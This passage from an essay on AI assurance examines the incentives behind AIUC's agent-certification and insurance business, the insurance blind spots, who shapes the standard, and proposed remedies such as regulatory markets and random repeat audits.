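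A reader of the certificate also wouldn't see some financial ties. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's early investors. Many companies build agents on Anthropic's models, so he has an interest in both the certifier and a major supplier to the companies it certifies. That is a reason for disclosure, though it doesn't suggest that anyone has improperly influenced a result.

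AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, responded to the comparison with rating agencies in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in the company. Kvist argued that Moody's had no "financial skin in the game" beyond its reputation, while AIUC would lose money if it certified bad agents. Dattani explained that AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells insurance on behalf of an insurer. The insurer would pay the claims, and AIUC's earnings would depend on how profitable the policies were. After large losses, AIUC would earn little or nothing from the insurance, and insurers might stop working with it.

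The founders often point to historical examples such as Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, started in Philadelphia in 1752, which developed building rules and inspections because it had to pay when houses burned down. Insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers pay it to test their products, and its safety mark on electrical goods is still widely trusted, so a certificate can remain credible even when the client pays for it.

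Kvist also told Fortune (2025) that agents passing the audit could get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. Unlike an ordinary pass-or-fail certificate, that would give vendors a reason to make an agent safer than the pass mark requires.

### How much AIUC stands to lose

Unlike Franklin's company, which paid for fires out of its own funds, AIUC doesn't pay claims from its own capital. According to Mindgard, it isn't a licensed insurer and works with partners such as Beazley, which has been named publicly. It earns a commission on premiums and may earn an extra one if losses stay low.

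Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, adds that ordinary commissions usually make up most of such an agent's insurance income, with the extra commission on top. Because an ordinary commission grows with the amount of insurance sold, it rewards AIUC for certifying more vendors, whether or not their AI agents are safe.

AIUC also earns money from certification. Kvist agreed on the podcast that a fee in the five to six figures was "broadly correct". AIUC doesn't appear to publish the split between its fee and insurance income, but an invented example shows why it is important.

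Suppose 100 vendors each pay AIUC $80,000 a year for certification and each buy a policy with a $50,000 premium. AIUC receives an ordinary commission of 15% and up to 5% more if losses are low.

| Source of income | Amount a year | Does it fall when agents cause losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification fees | $8,000,000 | Not directly |
| Ordinary commission | $750,000 | Not under a normal contract |
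| Extra commission for low losses | $250,000 | Yes |

In this example, less than 3% of AIUC's income depends directly on losses. Even if much tougher contracts made it lose the entire $1 million in commissions in a bad year, it would keep the $8 million in fees. A vendor that buys a certificate without insurance adds nothing to the amount at risk.

The founders have a better argument in the threat of losing AIUC's insurers. AIUC sells the certificate partly as a route to insurance, so if Beazley and others left after heavy losses, vendors would have less reason to pay the $80,000. But those losses could come late. Dattani noted that disputes over what early cyber insurance covered took years to resolve in court. A company under pressure to grow may care more about this year's sales.

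The insurers have much more to lose because they pay the claims. A buyer would learn a lot by asking whether the insurer reviewed the audit results and could demand a stricter test. If the insurer accepts any agent that AIUC certifies, the money it has at risk does little to keep certification rigorous until claims come in.

### Harms that insurance doesn't punish

Insurance can discourage leniency only about harms that lead to claims. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the first policy, for the voice-agent company ElevenLabs, covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. Why You Should Join lists more harms covered by AIUC's insurance in general, including brand damage, intellectual property infringement and faulty actions such as incorrect refunds, and says the insurance has limits of up to $50 million.

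AIUC doesn't seem to have published its policy wording, so outsiders can't check the exclusions. Some gaps follow from the way liability insurance works.

| Harm | Would it be likely to cost the insurer money? |
|---|---|
| An agent pays $40,000 in false refunds | Yes, if the policy covers faulty actions and the loss exceeds the deductible |
| An agent leaks a customer database | Yes, up to the policy's limit |
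| A hiring agent unfairly rejects people who never learn why | Rarely, because few of them would sue |
| A tutoring agent gives thousands of pupils slightly wrong explanations | Hardly ever, because each loss is small and hard to prove |
| An agent contributes to a disaster costing $5 billion | Only up to the limit, which is 1% of the damage if it is $50 million |

An insurer that pays $50 million for a $5 billion disaster has far too little reason to prevent it. AIUC's founders don't claim otherwise, and according to the podcast's introduction, the market may be unable to insure the largest AI risks. For those harms, and for unfair treatment that victims can't see, the insurance argument is a very weak answer to AIUC's critics.

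Instead of demanding safer agents, insurers can also charge more or exclude a harm that has become expensive. An exclusion protects the insurer and removes its incentive to check for that harm, which leaves the vendor's fee as the only financial incentive to test for it. Buyers should therefore read the exclusions alongside the list of tests.

### Who can change the standard

Many contributors to AIUC-1 have something to sell. Dattani said on the podcast that each quarter, companies seeking certification propose safeguards that have worked for them, and AIUC feeds these into the standard. Academic researchers, security leaders at large companies and firms that sell AI safeguards also contribute. According to Mindgard, ElevenLabs provided technical input and was also the first company to be certified.

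These people know how agents fail, so excluding them would probably make the standard worse. The large companies in the consortium also buy agents, and most buyers want tests that bad products fail. Still, a vendor could suggest a safeguard that it already has and its competitors lack. If adopted, the safeguard might be useful and also delay a rival's certificate by six months.

AIUC revised dozens of requirements in January 2026 and added a large group of controls for voice agents. ElevenLabs announced its insurance policy the next month. The timing isn't evidence of capture, because voice agents were spreading quickly and needed their own tests. The extra controls also mean more work for ElevenLabs. A public record of who proposed each change, and why AIUC accepted it, would let outsiders judge whether capture occurred.

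NIST's AI framework makes a useful comparison because a public body controls it.

| | AIUC-1 | NIST's AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Vendors, buyers, security firms and researchers | Anyone, through public comments and workshops |
| Who decides on changes | AIUC | NIST, under the government's direction |
| How often it changes | On a fixed date each quarter | Irregularly; version 1.0 dates from 2023 |
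| Cost to read | Free | Free |
| Cost to leave | The vendor loses its certificate and must pay for another audit | Low, because there is no certificate to lose |

Public control has its own risks. The White House told NIST which subjects to remove from its framework, and no vendor could have done that. But the instruction was published, so critics could name the subjects and the officials responsible, whereas AIUC can decide a similar question in a private meeting.

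Leaving AIUC-1 should still be fairly easy for most vendors. They commit for a year at a time and keep any safeguards they have built, and Dattani said AIUC's largest customer needed only a few hours from its security team. Leaving becomes harder once customers write the certificate into their contracts. A vendor with 40 such contracts couldn't leave without renegotiating all of them, and AIUC could then raise its fee or add requirements with little fear of losing the client.

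AIUC could be captured in many ways, but there is no clear sign so far that it has been. It could settle much of the argument by publishing how many agents apply, fail, pass after repairs and withdraw. It should also publish what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test, since Mindgard found no public procedure for that. If a certifier has never suspended a client after several years of quarterly testing, that would be a reason for suspicion.

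### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. Desai wants assessors to reveal their commercial relationships before work begins. But everyone in Gujarat already knew who paid the auditors, and 29% of audits were still false. Limits on how long an auditor could keep a client didn't solve the problem there either. The AICPA's independence rules are stronger than disclosure alone, but they bind accountants, and many people who test AI models aren't accountants.

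A public overseer could inspect auditors' files, as the PCAOB does for the auditors of public companies. The United States has no equivalent for AI auditors. An overseer would need people who can rerun attacks on a model, and they are scarce and expensive. The largest audit firms might also shape the overseer's rules to suit themselves. Desai raises the related concern that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers.

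Britain has chosen a gentler approach. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for making AI assurance a recognised profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and work on the skills auditors need. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A code could help honest auditors refuse a bad request, and a skills framework could help buyers spot unqualified auditors, but neither changes who pays the auditor. Because the plan is voluntary, a vendor can still hire an auditor who ignores it.

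Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going much further, with "regulatory markets". The government would set required results, such as a maximum rate of a particular harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw a regulator's licence if it performed badly. Private regulators might write better tests than a government agency and update them faster.

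Proposals for independent verification organisations work in a similar way, with licensed bodies competing to certify developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still choose who certifies them. A licensed body could attract more clients by offering an easier audit, as long as it stayed strict enough to keep its licence. To detect this, the state would need much of the expertise it had hoped to avoid hiring.

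California's SB 813 would have created a version of this system and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but it didn't become law in 2025. Dattani criticised the bill on The Cognitive Revolution for failing to make companies bear the risks they create. AIUC would gain from laws that expand the market for private oversight, so his objection to the legal protection went somewhat against his commercial interest.

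The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. This is a stronger version of AIUC's argument, since the insurer judging the risk would also pay for its mistakes with its own capital. But the proposal has the same blind spots for hidden and catastrophic harms. Insurers might also refuse to cover frontier developers at any affordable price, and the government would then have to decide whether to stop those developers or insure them itself.

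The research institute AVERI has proposed four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. The levels, still only a proposal, run from a limited audit over a fixed period to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. They don't by themselves make the auditor independent, so AVERI also calls for credible oversight of auditors.

Assigning auditors randomly has the best experimental support but the least political success. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to rate certain complex securities. The final law instead required a study and allowed the regulator to act, but the regulator never adopted such a system. For AI, a random choice could send a medical chatbot to a firm that mostly audits payment systems, so the choice would have to be limited to qualified firms. There may be only two or three, and each would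 need access to confidential models.

Random repeat checks avoid most of these difficulties, because the vendor can keep its auditor. If 100 vendors each paid $80,000 for a certificate, a 5% levy would raise $400,000, enough for 20 repeat tests at $20,000 each. If every client had a one-in-five chance of being retested, an auditor who invented results for ten clients would have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one of them retested. Someone other than AIUC or the auditor would have to choose the cases and publish the results. The AICPA could try this during the pilot of its joint offering with AIUC, before the full launch in 2027.
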